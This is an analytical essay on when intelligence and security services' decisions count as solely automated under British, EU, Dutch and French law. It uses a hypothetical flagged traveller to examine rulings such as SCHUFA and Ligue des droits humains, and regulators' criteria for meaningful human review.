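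An example that Baroness Williams, a Home Office minister, gave the Lords in December 2017 suggests a more practical reason. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch quoted it in a 2025 briefing for MPs. Williams said the services might use automated processing in a way "akin to a triage process to narrow down a field of inquiry", and might then decide to search their systems further. She accepted that such a decision arguably has a significant effect on the person. If it does, the meaningful-involvement reading would require someone to assess the case whenever software chose whose records to search next. The opportunity test spares the services this work, which is a plausible motive for the amendment, although Williams was speaking more than seven years before Parliament passed it.

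### Section 96(4) word by word

The subsection concerns what the "decision-making process" includes, so an inspector could apply it to a diagram of the system without examining individual cases. The phrase also implies that the opportunity must come before the decision. If the analyst reviews the flag the day after the service has told the border police to refuse the man, the review is not part of the process that led to that decision. The police rules in the same Act support this view, because under them the original decision still counts as solely automated even if a human later reconsiders it.

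The text does not require anyone to use the opportunity. Suppose the software drafts the report on the traveller and sends it at midnight unless an analyst stops it, and the analyst on duty never opens the draft. This would be a solely automated decision even on the any-step reading, because no human did anything. On a literal reading of section 96(4), it is not entirely automated, because the analyst could have rejected the draft. The statutory test can therefore be weaker than any of the three readings.

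Big Brother Watch read the subsection the same way and compared it to approving a cookie banner without even having to click. The comparison is fair, but the organization was wrong to warn in its briefing that decisions with legal effects might no longer count as significant because the Bill deleted a sentence from section 97. The Bill moved the substance of that sentence into section 96(3), which now covers both sections.

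*The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, gives a different reading. It describes an entirely automated decision as one where no person has "reviewed, influenced, or authorised the outcome" before it takes effect. This would be a better rule, since the analyst would at least have to open the draft. But it requires a person to act, not just to have the chance to, and the guide does not explain how the word "opportunity" could mean that. The guide also says the Act gives people affected by the services' decisions safeguards that section 80 does not contain.

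An opportunity must still be real. If the analyst's account has no permission to use the "reject" button, or the draft appears on the screen for two seconds, most people would say the analyst had no opportunity. The analyst with two hundred flags to clear before midnight is a harder case. At ten minutes each, reading all the files would take more than thirty-three hours. A court that considered each flag separately would find an opportunity every time, because the analyst could have chosen to read that file. If it considered all the flags together, it might conclude that the service had made it impossible to review most of the files properly.

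Under section 96(4), the opportunity to influence the decision may belong to any "human being", who need not work for the service, know anything about couriers or have authority over the case. For the general regime, Baroness Jones, a technology minister, wrote in January 2025 that human intervention should come from someone who acts competently and has the authority to correct a wrongful outcome. The words of section 96(4) would even include the person being assessed. If an automated vetting system asked candidates to complete a questionnaire, each of them would have an opportunity to influence the decision. A court is unlikely to accept that this takes the decision outside the ban, but to reject the argument it would have to add a limit that the text does not state.

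The three verbs are alternatives, so a process that lets someone "influence" the decision need not let them reject it. An analyst who can add a comment to the report but cannot hold it back has some influence. An engineer who sets the threshold in advance might too. Suppose the software scores each traveller from 0 to 100 and reports everyone above 80 to the border police without further review, and the man scores 84. If the engineer had set the threshold at 85, the man would have entered the country, so in the everyday sense the engineer influenced what happened to him.

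There are two good arguments against counting that influence. First, the subsection refers to influencing "the decision", which most naturally means the decision about this man, and the engineer chose 80 without knowing that he existed. Second, people design every automated system and set its thresholds, so if their choices counted, no process would ever be entirely automated and section 96(1) would forbid nothing. Courts avoid interpretations that leave a provision without effect.

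Some choices are closer to the individual case. If an informant reports that a courier will be on a particular flight, the analyst might lower the threshold to 70 for that flight. The analyst then has a reason connected with these passengers, but still has not considered any of them individually. The better view is that this is not enough either, because the process gives no one a chance to decide differently about the man once the software has picked him out.

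### Literal and purposive arguments

A lawyer for the service would begin by arguing that, in the ordinary meaning of the word, people can have an opportunity and not take it. The drafters also knew how to require more, since they wrote "meaningful human involvement" in the same section of the 2025 Act, and courts usually assume that Parliament means different things when it uses different words side by side. This contrast is the strongest point in favour of the literal reading. However, it proves only that the services' test is less demanding than the general one, which leaves open whether a token opportunity is sufficient.

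The service could also argue that its reading gives more certainty. Whether a system has a review step is a matter of fact, while whether the review is meaningful is a matter of degree, and analysts who work in secret cannot wait for published court rulings to settle where the line is. But the trouble with "influence" shows that this certainty is limited. The reading would also let a service take any system outside the ban by adding a review step that only requires someone to press a button.

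The last argument is about speed. The man lands in the morning, other flags are waiting, and a real courier might get through if the service assesses each one thoroughly. This is a serious concern in an emergency, but many decisions are not urgent, and a vetting decision can usually wait a day. Parliament made a different rule for the police, who also face emergencies. For reasons such as national security, they may take a solely automated decision without first setting up the usual safeguards, provided that they reconsider it as soon as reasonably practicable and with meaningful human involvement. A similar rule for the intelligence services would have let them act immediately and required a person to reconsider the decision soon afterwards.

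The traveller's lawyer would argue that section 96 is meant to prevent software from making important decisions about people without a person taking responsibility. If an unused button satisfies the section, the service can defeat that purpose with almost no effort, so a court should require the analyst to have actually considered the case. Section 97 supports this argument. Where the law authorises an entirely automated decision, the person affected can often ask the service to take a new one that is not entirely automated. On the literal reading, the service could comply by running the software again while an analyst sat nearby, free to intervene, and Parliament is very unlikely to have intended that as a remedy.

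The service can dispute each step. The purpose may have been only to make sure that somebody can stop the machine, and an opportunity to do so achieves that even if nobody uses it. In any case, Parliament chose the new wording in 2025, so its intention then counts for more than the general aims of 2018. The ban also still has some effect on the literal reading, because it forbids a system that sends reports to the border police without giving anyone a chance to interrupt it. The service has a weaker reply to the argument from section 97. It could say that its general duty to process data fairly would prevent such a sham, but that duty is not part of the definition and is subject to a national security exemption.

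Evidence of what ministers intended might help a court choose between possible meanings. *Pepper v Hart*, a House of Lords decision, allows judges to consult ministers' statements in Parliament when an Act is ambiguous. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024) cites the decision as a reason for collecting ministers' contributions to the debates. The explanatory notes don't help because they repeat the disputed words.

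The most defensible interpretation lies between the two positions. An opportunity should mean that a person knew about the flag, had the time and information to assess it, and had the power to change the result. This gives the word its ordinary meaning and excludes the two-second screen, the candidate's questionnaire and the engineer's threshold. It does not require the analyst to make any effort, so a decision is outside the ban even if the analyst has an hour for the traveller's file and spends forty seconds on it. A court could reach another result only by rewriting the subsection.

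### The traveller case under the three readings

The table compares two analysts who both forward the flag on the traveller. One has never rejected a flag and passes this one on without assessing it. The other reads the file, considers the man's job and bookings, and is free to hold the report back. In the table, the analyst's report counts as the decision, and the airport officer's role is left out.

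| Reading | The analyst who never rejects a flag | The analyst who reads the file |
|---|---|---|
| Any human step | Outside the rule, because a person forwarded the flag | Outside the rule |
| Meaningful involvement | Solely automated, because nobody assessed the case | Outside the rule |
| Determination | Solely automated, because the flag was enough to produce the report | Outside the rule if something in the file could have changed the analyst's mind; otherwise solely automated |

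Under the any-step reading, the two analysts are legally the same, although the difference between them would matter a great deal to the traveller. The meaningful-involvement and determination readings differ only over a reviewer who works carefully but would never go against the software. This reviewer may read every page and still conclude each time that the system must have detected something they missed.

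Under the determination reading, a flag is best understood to settle the outcome if the report would have gone out whatever else the file contained. It is not enough that the man would have entered the country without the flag, because that is true of almost every case that begins with a flag, including one on which an analyst then spends a week. When an analyst never rejects a flag, the flag fairly clearly settles the outcome. If that analyst receives two hundred flags from the software in the earlier example of a million travellers, about 191 will concern innocent people, and all 191 will go to the border police. The override rate, which is the share of automated results that human reviewers reject, is zero when it should be above ninety per cent.

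The same statistic could mislead if the software were much more accurate. When 99 flags in 100 are correct, a careful analyst will also forward nearly all of them, leaving a record much like a careless analyst's. An overseer would then have to find out how the analyst treats the incorrect flags, perhaps by slipping some known errors into the queue.

The British services are unlikely to face that enquiry under section 96, which does not cover a decision that a person had an opportunity to influence, even if the software in fact settled it. The Dutch ban leaves more room for the determination reading, since it concerns what a measure is based on. But that reading is hard for analysts to apply to their own decisions, because they may honestly believe they are making up their own minds. An oversight body can apply it more easily if it can compare hundreds of an analyst's decisions with the flags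 behind them.

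## When one body scores and another decides

The comparison of the two analysts left out the airport officer who refused the traveller entry. The officer read a report, considered it and chose, which looks like a human decision on any reading of "solely". If the refusal is the only decision, the software only supplied information, however closely the officer followed it. If the software's flag is also a decision, a court has to examine a step that the service regards as preparation. The EU's Court of Justice faced the same question in a dispute over a loan.

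### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to pay their debts. It puts a person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the group has. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy when she asked which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse declined to intervene, and OQ went to court. The judges in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

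In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a score calculated by one body can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, even if another body acts on it. The Court considered the article's three conditions in turn: a decision, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under one of its recitals a decision "may include a measure", and Article 22 also covers acts that significantly affect people without changing their legal position. The Court concluded that the word is broad enough to include the result of a calculation.

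The Court dealt with the condition of automation in a single paragraph. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, so the condition was met. Because the Court asked about the score, the work of the lender's staff made no difference at this point. The Court would have had to find out what they did if it had asked whether the refusal of the loan was solely automated.

The lender's conduct mattered only to the condition about effects. A score affects an applicant only if someone uses it, so the Court relied on a finding by the Wiesbaden judges that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". When a bank "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the score significantly affects the applicant, and producing it is itself a decision.

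The Court supported this reading with two arguments about the purpose of Article 22. If scoring were only preparation, an agency could avoid the article by leaving the last step to someone else, even though its software had in effect determined the outcome. People could also be left without the "meaningful information about the logic involved" to which anyone subject to an automated decision is entitled. The agency would not owe them this information because it had decided nothing, and the bank generally would not have it.

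The ruling still allows credit scoring, but a score of this kind must fall under one of the exceptions in Article 22 and meet that exception's safeguards.

### How strong "strongly" is

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that whether the score counts as a decision depends on a factual finding. The same score could therefore be a decision when it goes to a bank that always follows it, but only information when it goes to a more sceptical bank. The agency's legal position depends on what its customers do, which it may not know.

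The Court also set no threshold. It used "almost all cases" to describe the evidence in that case, but "strongly" could mean much less. If the border police refused six in ten of the travellers whom a service flagged, lawyers on both sides could cite the ruling. In Britain, guidance from before the 2025 Act set a higher threshold. The ICO's *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR on fairness?* tells organisations to find the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the effect on the person. Someone who only enters the data before that step has no meaningful part in the decision.

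Recipients of a score can use it very differently from how they say they do. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that employers using recruitment software generally required managers to review candidates' scores and choose by hand. But the regulator found that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

Two later rulings built on SCHUFA without setting the threshold. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to a public body two weeks afterwards. The Austrian employment service used software to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work, but its advisers had the final say. The court held that the estimate could still be a decision if it largely determined what the advisers did, and sent the case back for findings on that. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month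 because of a credit assessment. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A credit agency that objects on grounds of trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

A body also cannot avoid Article 22 just by following the AI Act. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues, in light of SCHUFA, that a body may meet the Act's human oversight duties and still be taking an automated decision.

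### The Dutch advice on risk selection

A Dutch court had faced a similar question in 2020, when it ruled on SyRI, a government system that linked data from many agencies to detect welfare fraud. Campaigners argued that submitting a risk report about someone was already an automated decision. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts that the court accepted that the report affected the person significantly, though it had no legal effect. The court did not rule on Article 22, but found that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

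After SCHUFA, the Dutch state's lawyers advised the government that opaque algorithmic risk profiles with no legislation behind them were most probably illegal, according to the MP Six Dijkstra's summary in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2024). Another MP, Krul, worried that the ruling might even stop the tax authorities from using decision rules that were hardly algorithmic. Members asked for a list of every government algorithm that might be unlawful.

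Whether a profile counted as a decision mattered because the Netherlands' general exception to Article 22 does not extend to profiling, so a profile that did count would usually have needed its own law. The state secretary for taxation asked the data protection authority for its view. In October 2024 the authority advised that selecting people for a closer look can fall outside the ban, which gave the government a way to avoid needing such laws. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025), ministers explained that the advice had changed how they saw the request for a list and that a government-wide inventory no longer seemed necessary.

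Ministers saw no conflict with SCHUFA because the advice required the official handling a selected case to check whether the assumption behind the selection holds for that person. This is a good answer in principle, since an official who makes this check will reject many of the cases that the software wrongly selects. Whether officials actually make it is a factual question, like the one about the banks. Ministers could have used an inventory to find out, but they replied only that, as far as they knew, agencies used selection in the permitted way.

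### What carries over to intelligence services

SCHUFA interprets the GDPR, which does not apply to national security, so the ruling does not bind the AIVD when the agency flags a traveller. It has even less force against MI5, because British courts need not follow EU rulings made after Brexit. A Dutch airport officer does act within the scope of EU law, but SCHUFA gives the traveller limited help against the officer because it places the automated decision with the body that produced the score. To win against the border police, the traveller would have to show that the officer's own act was solely automated, a question the Court did not have to answer.

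The argument about circumvention applies equally to intelligence work, and a national court could adopt it when interpreting its own statute. It would matter under section 96 of the British Act. If the decision is the refusal at the airport, the officer had an opportunity to influence it, and the ban does not apply even if the service's software sent the report by itself. If the report is itself a decision, only an opportunity to influence it before it was sent counts. Dutch drafters need the argument less, because Article 36(3) of the 2026 bill expressly covers certain disclosures to bodies that can act against the person.

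An important weakness in the comparison is that SCHUFA's customers received the software's result unchanged, whereas an analyst normally reviews a flag before it becomes a report. If the analyst has assessed the case, the report is no longer just the result of a calculation. The reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment therefore fits reports that software sends automatically, and arguably those that follow nominal review, but not intelligence reports in general.

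It would also be harder to prove that the border police draw strongly on flags. Someone would have to match the service's records of which reports began as flags with the police's records of what happened to the people named. The police do not have the service's records, and the service may never see the police's. An oversight body that can inspect only the service would not be able to tell how strongly the police rely on flags.

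### The French procedure for algorithms

French law adds a safeguard between detecting a suspicious pattern and identifying the person behind it. Article L851-3 of the Internal Security Code, introduced in 2015, allows software to scan communications data, such as who contacted whom and when, for patterns that may reveal a terrorist threat. The prime minister authorises each algorithm after an opinion from the CNCTR, an independent commission that reviews surveillance requests. The software is not allowed to identify anyone. If it detects a suspicious pattern, the intelligence service needs a further authorisation, again after the commission's opinion, to identify the person and collect the related data. The service then has sixty days to use the data and must destroy them unless there is serious evidence to confirm the threat.

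A flag therefore cannot lead directly to identification or a refusal of entry. But it can be the entire basis of a request to identify someone, and the officials who consider that request see only an anonymous pattern. They can judge whether the pattern is alarming, but they cannot tell that the telephone belongs to a member of cabin crew, because his identity is what the service wants permission to discover. Anonymity protects everyone whose data the software scans, but it also means the first reviewers cannot see the facts most likely to clear an innocent person. The sixty-day limit partly makes up for this, since the service needs more than the flag to keep the person's data.

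EU law applies to this procedure despite its security purpose, because the scanning involves telecommunications companies. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice held that the national security exclusion covers what a state does itself, but not the duties it imposes on such companies. The Court also required a human to re-examine every positive result individually, by non-automated means, before the authorities take any measure that adversely affects the person concerned. It gave the example of collecting that person's data in real time, which happens much earlier than an arrest or a refusal of entry.

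France has changed the scope of the article several times, and the main dispute is over web addresses, which can show what a person has read. In June 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down an extension of the technique to drug trafficking. According to Theatrum Belli's *La transformation du renseignement face aux ruptures du monde*, a summary of a parliamentary report, the ruling also called into question the existing permission to scan full addresses for other purposes. The government tried again in April 2026 with a military programming bill. According to the Sénat's *Actualisation de la programmation militaire*, Article 18 of the bill rewrote the procedure to restore the use of full addresses. The article also extended the technique to organised crime, according to the full opinion of the Sénat's law committee.

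Members of the left-wing party La France insoumise tabled an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to delete Article 18, and called its safeguards cosmetic. The sponsors of another amendment there objected to the test for scanning an address, which required serious reasons to think that it could lead to material used for the threats in question. They thought almost anything might pass. The Constitutional Council ruled on the legislation on 6 August, and the president promulgated *LOI no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) ten days later. The steps set out above come from the article as it stood before that law. According to Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026), six algorithms were in service in June, when the government reported to parliament on their use against terrorism.

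### When a partner's flag arrives as a report

The French safeguard depends on everyone who uses a flag knowing that it came from automated analysis. Services may lose that knowledge when they share intelligence, as another invented version of the traveller's case illustrates.

A foreign service runs its own software over telephone records, and the traveller gets a high score. An analyst there writes to the AIVD that "reporting indicates" he carries money for the armed group. Analysts often use such phrases to protect sources, and this one would have written the same sentence if an informant had watched him take the cash. The AIVD files the report and grades it as probably true, because the foreign service has usually been right. But the service earned that reputation mostly with reports from informants, so the grade doesn't show how reliable its software is.

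A month later the AIVD's own software flags the man. The analyst on duty searches the files, finds the foreign report and concludes that there are two separate grounds for suspicion. The border police receive a note that describes the information as "corroborated" and refuse him entry. Nobody lied, and the analyst did what a conscientious reviewer should do, but the only evidence anyone ever had about the man was the output of software.

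The foreign report's value depends on whether it is independent of the AIVD's own flag, which the analyst cannot see. In the earlier example of a million travellers, only about four flags in a hundred are right. If the partner's software is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the AIVD's software, it would flag about 40 of the 45 couriers and only one of the 1,000 innocent people whom the AIVD's software flags, so a man flagged by both is almost certainly a courier. But if both systems look for the same pattern in the same records, they will flag the same people, and the chance that a flagged man is a courier stays at about four in a hundred. The words "reporting indicates" could describe either case, or one in which the partner looked at the man only because the AIVD had once sent it his name.

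Services have lost important qualifications in this way even when no software was involved. Canadian police described Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, to the Americans as an Islamic extremist. In 2002 the United States sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. A Canadian commission of inquiry later found no basis for the description and criticised the police for sharing information about him without the usual restrictions on its use. An automated score is easier to misread than an officer's opinion, because its reliability depends on error rates that a short report will probably leave out.

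It is hard to say who broke a sole-basis rule in the invented chain. The partner took no measure and may have no such rule. Article 60 of the 2017 Act bans measures based solely on the results of the automated analysis it regulates, and a lawyer for the AIVD could argue that this covers only the AIVD's own analysis. Article 36 of the 2026 bill refers to "automated results" without that limit, so the note to the police would probably breach it. But the AIVD could not have known, and a ban does little to guide a service that cannot tell when it applies. OQ's bank was better placed because it knew it was using a score.

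The obvious remedy is to label reports that rest on automated analysis. Partners commonly share intelligence on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission, and they dislike questions about sources. But the AIVD could ask whether any person had direct knowledge of what the report describes without asking who the source was, and a yes or no would reveal very little. If the partner refused to answer, the AIVD could decline to treat the report as a separate ground. It would then sometimes disregard a genuine informant and perhaps let a courier through, but this drawback is smaller if the AIVD still uses the report as a reason to investigate.

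### Who reaches a human at all

All these versions of the case concern a man whom software has picked out. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale examined what Article 22 means for a process with both automated and human stages. Such a process can have adequate human involvement overall even though software alone handles some people's cases. An early automated stage can also rule out outcomes that a human might have chosen later. In a 2022 review for Jotwell, Mireille Hildebrandt thought the most significant problem was perhaps the law's focus on the final decision, because earlier automated steps shape the choices open to whoever makes it.

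For the roughly 1,000 travellers whom the software flags, this argument adds little to the requirement of human involvement, because each case goes to an analyst. If the analyst assesses it properly, an innocent traveller suffers an unwanted look at their records but can still enter the country.

Software alone lets the other 999,000 through. Five of them are couriers, and missing them harms the public, but it is not really an adverse measure against the couriers. Binns and Veale also asked whether an effect is "significant" if it could have happened or only if it did. If possible effects were enough, all million travellers would have been subject to an automated decision, and the service would need a human to consider each of them, which would defeat the purpose of the software. A rule against adverse measures can reasonably exclude people who got the outcome they wanted.

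Sorting cases can do harm even when a human decides every one. The British Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applications into streams by risk, and officials then decided each application. According to *When Is a Decision Automated?*, the department defended the tool by saying it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It promised a review and stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear a legal challenge to it. The defence would have been convincing if officials treated all the streams alike. A higher refusal rate in the high-risk stream would not have disproved it, since those applications may have been weaker. A better test would have been for officials to decide a sample of applications without knowing the stream.

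The argument is strongest when being passed over is itself the harm. Suppose a service has 5,000 people on a watch list, and each year software chooses 500 of them for an analyst to reconsider. The analyst reviews them carefully and removes many. The other 4,500 stay on the list and are still refused visas, although nobody has looked at their cases again. An inspector who checked only the analyst's work would find it excellent. The Dutch list of covered acts does not mention leaving someone on a watch list, and under a rule about "decisions" the service could say it had made none about the 4,500. The service could estimate the size of the problem by giving the analyst another 50 names, drawn at random from the 4,500, and counting how many the analyst removes.

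## What a human reviewer must do

When a traveller's case does reach an analyst, the outcome depends on what the analyst does with it, and the statutes give little guidance beyond the words "meaningful" in Britain and "assessed" in the Dutch bill. Data protection regulators have given more specific guidance. It does not bind MI5 or the AIVD, because it interprets general data protection law and the rules for police, but a court or oversight body deciding whether an analyst really assessed a flag would probably start with it.

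The EU's data protection authorities completed the oldest guidelines in February 2018. Privacy International had relied on a draft of them. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London Councils, quotes the part that later regulators kept. Human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision". Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. The British regulator, the ICO, has since expanded this into five criteria in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft of 31 March. The consultation on the draft ran until 29 May (ICO, 2026).

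Between them, the regulators expect a reviewer to have competence, authority to reject the automated result, access to the data behind it, enough time, and reasons of their own. They agree more on competence and authority than on the other three.

### Authority and competence

Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer must have "discretion and authority to alter the decision". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, gives more practical advice in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It recommends that job descriptions expressly mention the power to override, and that reviewers be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

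A reviewer's formal authority to change an automated result may have little effect in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted jobseekers into three categories, and advisers could change the result. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited such changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

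Intelligence analysts are under pressure to pass flags on. An analyst who clears a man later found to be a courier may have to explain the decision to an inquiry, but an innocent man whose flag is passed on can seldom prove that anyone made a mistake. A service that wants its analysts to reject flags therefore has to defend rejections that were reasonable at the time, even when they turn out badly.

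A competent reviewer understands both the tool and the subject. The ICO concentrates on the tool, and says the reviewer must understand its logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The EDPS also wants reviewers to be qualified in the subject, and suggests periodically testing how well they decide without the software. In the traveller's case, an analyst who knows how airline crews travel may see at once why the man's bookings look odd. An analyst who knows that about 96 flags in 100 are wrong will look for an innocent explanation instead of assuming that the flag is probably right and looking for confirmation.

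In 2025, the case about the employment service's software returned to an Austrian court, which had to decide whether the service's decisions were solely automated. According to Shoosmiths, several controls counted against that conclusion. The service trained its advisers to make independent assessments, people routinely scrutinised the results and kept records, and jobseekers could discuss the outcome and obtain an independent review. An intelligence service could adopt most of these controls, but it could hardly discuss the outcome with the traveller.

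### The data behind the flag

The regulators differ most on what the reviewer must look at. The ICO asks for "the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based", and its older guidance for police requires the reviewer to consider "all the available input and output data". Both cover what the software used and produced. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), goes further. Reviewers should be able to decide whether other information is relevant, and if they are not free to do so, the decision may still count as solely automated.

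In an example from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the attendance data and issues a warning. The ICO considers this meaningful involvement. In a similar example from the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker who clocked in late, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist appointment that day. The manager in the ICO's example could fit the regulator's description without learning why the employee was late.

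Only the Dutch version would help the traveller. An analyst who studies only his bookings and telephone records will find the same pattern the software found, because the pattern is real. His job clears him, but it may be recorded in another file.

Reviewers also need to know why the software picked someone out. In August 2025 the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported in an annex to a letter, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), that the tax service was using more than 100 selection tools. The selection criteria came from general experience for 40 per cent of the tools, and nobody had recorded their source for almost 15 per cent. If nobody knows what assumption led to a selection, an official can hardly check whether it holds for a particular taxpayer.

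The same letter provides some of the information that a government-wide inventory, which ministers decided against, would have contained. The tax service said that people intervened in the use of more than three quarters of the tools and that nobody did for almost 15 per cent. For a few, it did not know. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did not accept the larger figure as proof that the intervention was meaningful and told the service to find out whether it was. British organisations seem to have similar difficulties, since a draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) mentions evidence of "inconsistent implementation".

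### Time and reasons

Reviewers need time to meet the ICO's five criteria, but the criteria don't mention it. When the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance in July 2025, it warned in *Better decision-making with AI* that time constraints can affect the outcome of a decision and that human intervention must not be merely symbolic. The EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during review, and breaks for people who make high-stakes decisions.

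None of them specifies how many minutes a review should take, which is probably right because cases differ so much. But a service could set its own figure and plan its staffing around it. At ten minutes each, the two hundred flags in the earlier example would require five analysts working an eight-hour shift. If the service assigns only one, it is accepting in advance that most of the reviews will be nominal.

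The last element, reasons of one's own, is more of an inference from the guidance than a rule in it. The ICO tells organisations to record how a human was involved, and the EDPS looks for evidence that every decision can be traced to its grounds. In its 2025 report, which it does not present as an interpretation of the law, the EDPS says that a process is in effect automated if people accept a result mainly because a machine produced it, and that organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should presume this is happening. A reviewer therefore needs a reason such as "He paid cash for six tickets on a route couriers use, and he has no job that explains the trips", rather than "The system flagged him". Such a reason counts even if every fact in it comes from the same data the system used.

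Requiring reviewers to give reasons can also favour the software's result. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the hypothetical example of an interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, while an algorithm has scored the applicant's leadership at nine. The interviewer's impression is hard to put into words, so if reviewers must explain only their disagreements with the software, agreeing is easier. When threats are rare, most flags are wrong, so analysts should instead have to explain why a flag goes forward and be free to reject one in a line.

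Even a reviewer with all five may not use them if the employer rewards something else. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared tax data with what welfare recipients had declared, and staff were formally responsible for checking the resulting debts. According to the EDPS, many processed the notices without proper review because management set targets for the number issued. An intelligence service would create the same incentive if it measured output by the number of reports it sent to the border police.

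### What the EU Court required for passenger data

The closest rulings on security data come from the EU's Court of Justice. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), on the French algorithms, the Court required individual re-examination by non-automated means but said little about what that involves. It was much more specific in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022).

The CJEU (2022) upheld a 2016 EU directive on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold, but only by interpreting it strictly. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, had challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive. Airlines send the records to a passenger information unit in each member state, where software compares them with databases and with preset criteria, such as suspicious travel patterns. Staff must then review each hit individually, and they pass on to the police and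 other authorities only those that need further examination.

The human check matters partly because the software is often wrong. In 2018 and 2019, individual review showed that at least five out of six people the software had flagged were incorrect hits. The Court took this figure from a European Commission review and concluded that the suitability of the whole system "essentially depends" on how well the human check works.

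This override rate is encouraging, since reviewers who reject five hits in six are plainly not approving every hit. Some of the rejections must have been easy, though, such as when a passenger merely shared a name with a wanted person. The flag on the traveller is harder to review because there is no mistaken identity to discover. The rate also doesn't show whether reviewers were right about the hits they accepted.

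The CJEU requires member states to give the unit's staff clear rules and objective criteria for checking whether a hit concerns someone who may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminates. If, after the review, the unit has nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, it must not pass the result on. The unit must document its reviews and have the people and equipment to carry them out. The Court set no more specific rule about time.

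This makes rejection the default. An analyst who has read the traveller's file and has only a vague unease must drop the case. A duty merely to "assess" the flag would let the analyst send it on. But the Court did not require evidence from outside the booking data, so a pattern of bookings could still be enough if the analyst had good reasons to find it suspicious.

The ruling also covers the officer at the airport. An authority that receives a result must consider the human review and, where applicable, "give preference" to it over the software's result, so the officer has to know about both. An officer who read only that "reporting indicates" something couldn't tell whether the conclusion came from a reviewer or a machine.

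The CJEU and the EDPS disagree about software that is usually wrong. The EDPS considers that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm has design flaws and should not go into use until the organisation has dealt with them. By that standard, the passenger system should never have gone into use. The CJEU accepted that the many false positives weakened the case for the system, but considered it sufficient that the system had already helped to identify passengers who presented a risk.

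The Court has the better argument where the target is rare. Even good software then produces mostly false flags, as in the example of a million travellers, and no realistic redesign would change that. The EDPS's advice better suits a benefits office, where a high error rate more likely means the tool is badly built. The advice is also a useful warning, because a service that relies on analysts to remove nearly all the software's mistakes has to fund and test their work as carefully as the software.

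### The objection to self-learning systems

The directive allows processing only against "pre-determined" criteria. The CJEU held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each, without human intervention or review. The Court added that if nobody can tell why a program produced a hit, the individual review becomes "redundant", evidently meaning pointless, and the person affected may be unable to challenge the result in court.

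The argument about opacity applies equally to some systems that do not change their own criteria. A developer can train a neural network on old travel records and then freeze it, so that it applies the same criteria to every passenger until somebody approves a new version. A government could argue that the prohibition does not apply to such a network because its criteria stay fixed. But the reasons for its results may be just as obscure as those of a system that keeps learning.

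The prohibition comes from the wording of one directive and does not extend to intelligence law. The opacity argument does apply there, and it raises a problem for the Dutch bill of 2026. The risk applications for which the bill requires human assessment include tools whose output a human is least able to assess. A service could use software that shows which bookings raised the score. This would be an improvement, although the EDPS warns that a coherent explanation can make a flawed result more convincing. An analyst who cannot find out why the software chose the man can still examine his case from the beginning, but this takes longer and is more like a small investigation than a review.

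### Lists, summaries and second reviewers

The analyst with two hundred flags might check twenty of them, find the work sound, and approve the whole list. The ICO explicitly rejects this approach. It says the reviewer should apply the criteria to every decision, because occasional spot checks leave some people with no check at all. About nine of the two hundred flags will be right, so a sample of twenty will contain roughly one courier. The analyst can use the sample to estimate how accurate the list is overall, but not to determine whether a particular person outside the sample was flagged correctly. Sampling is better suited to auditing, for which the EDPS gives the example of checking ten per cent of the decision logs.

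However, a rule about adverse measures need not forbid rejecting flags in bulk. If the analyst discovers that thirty flags come from one airline's faulty crew records, dropping them all at once harms none of the passengers.

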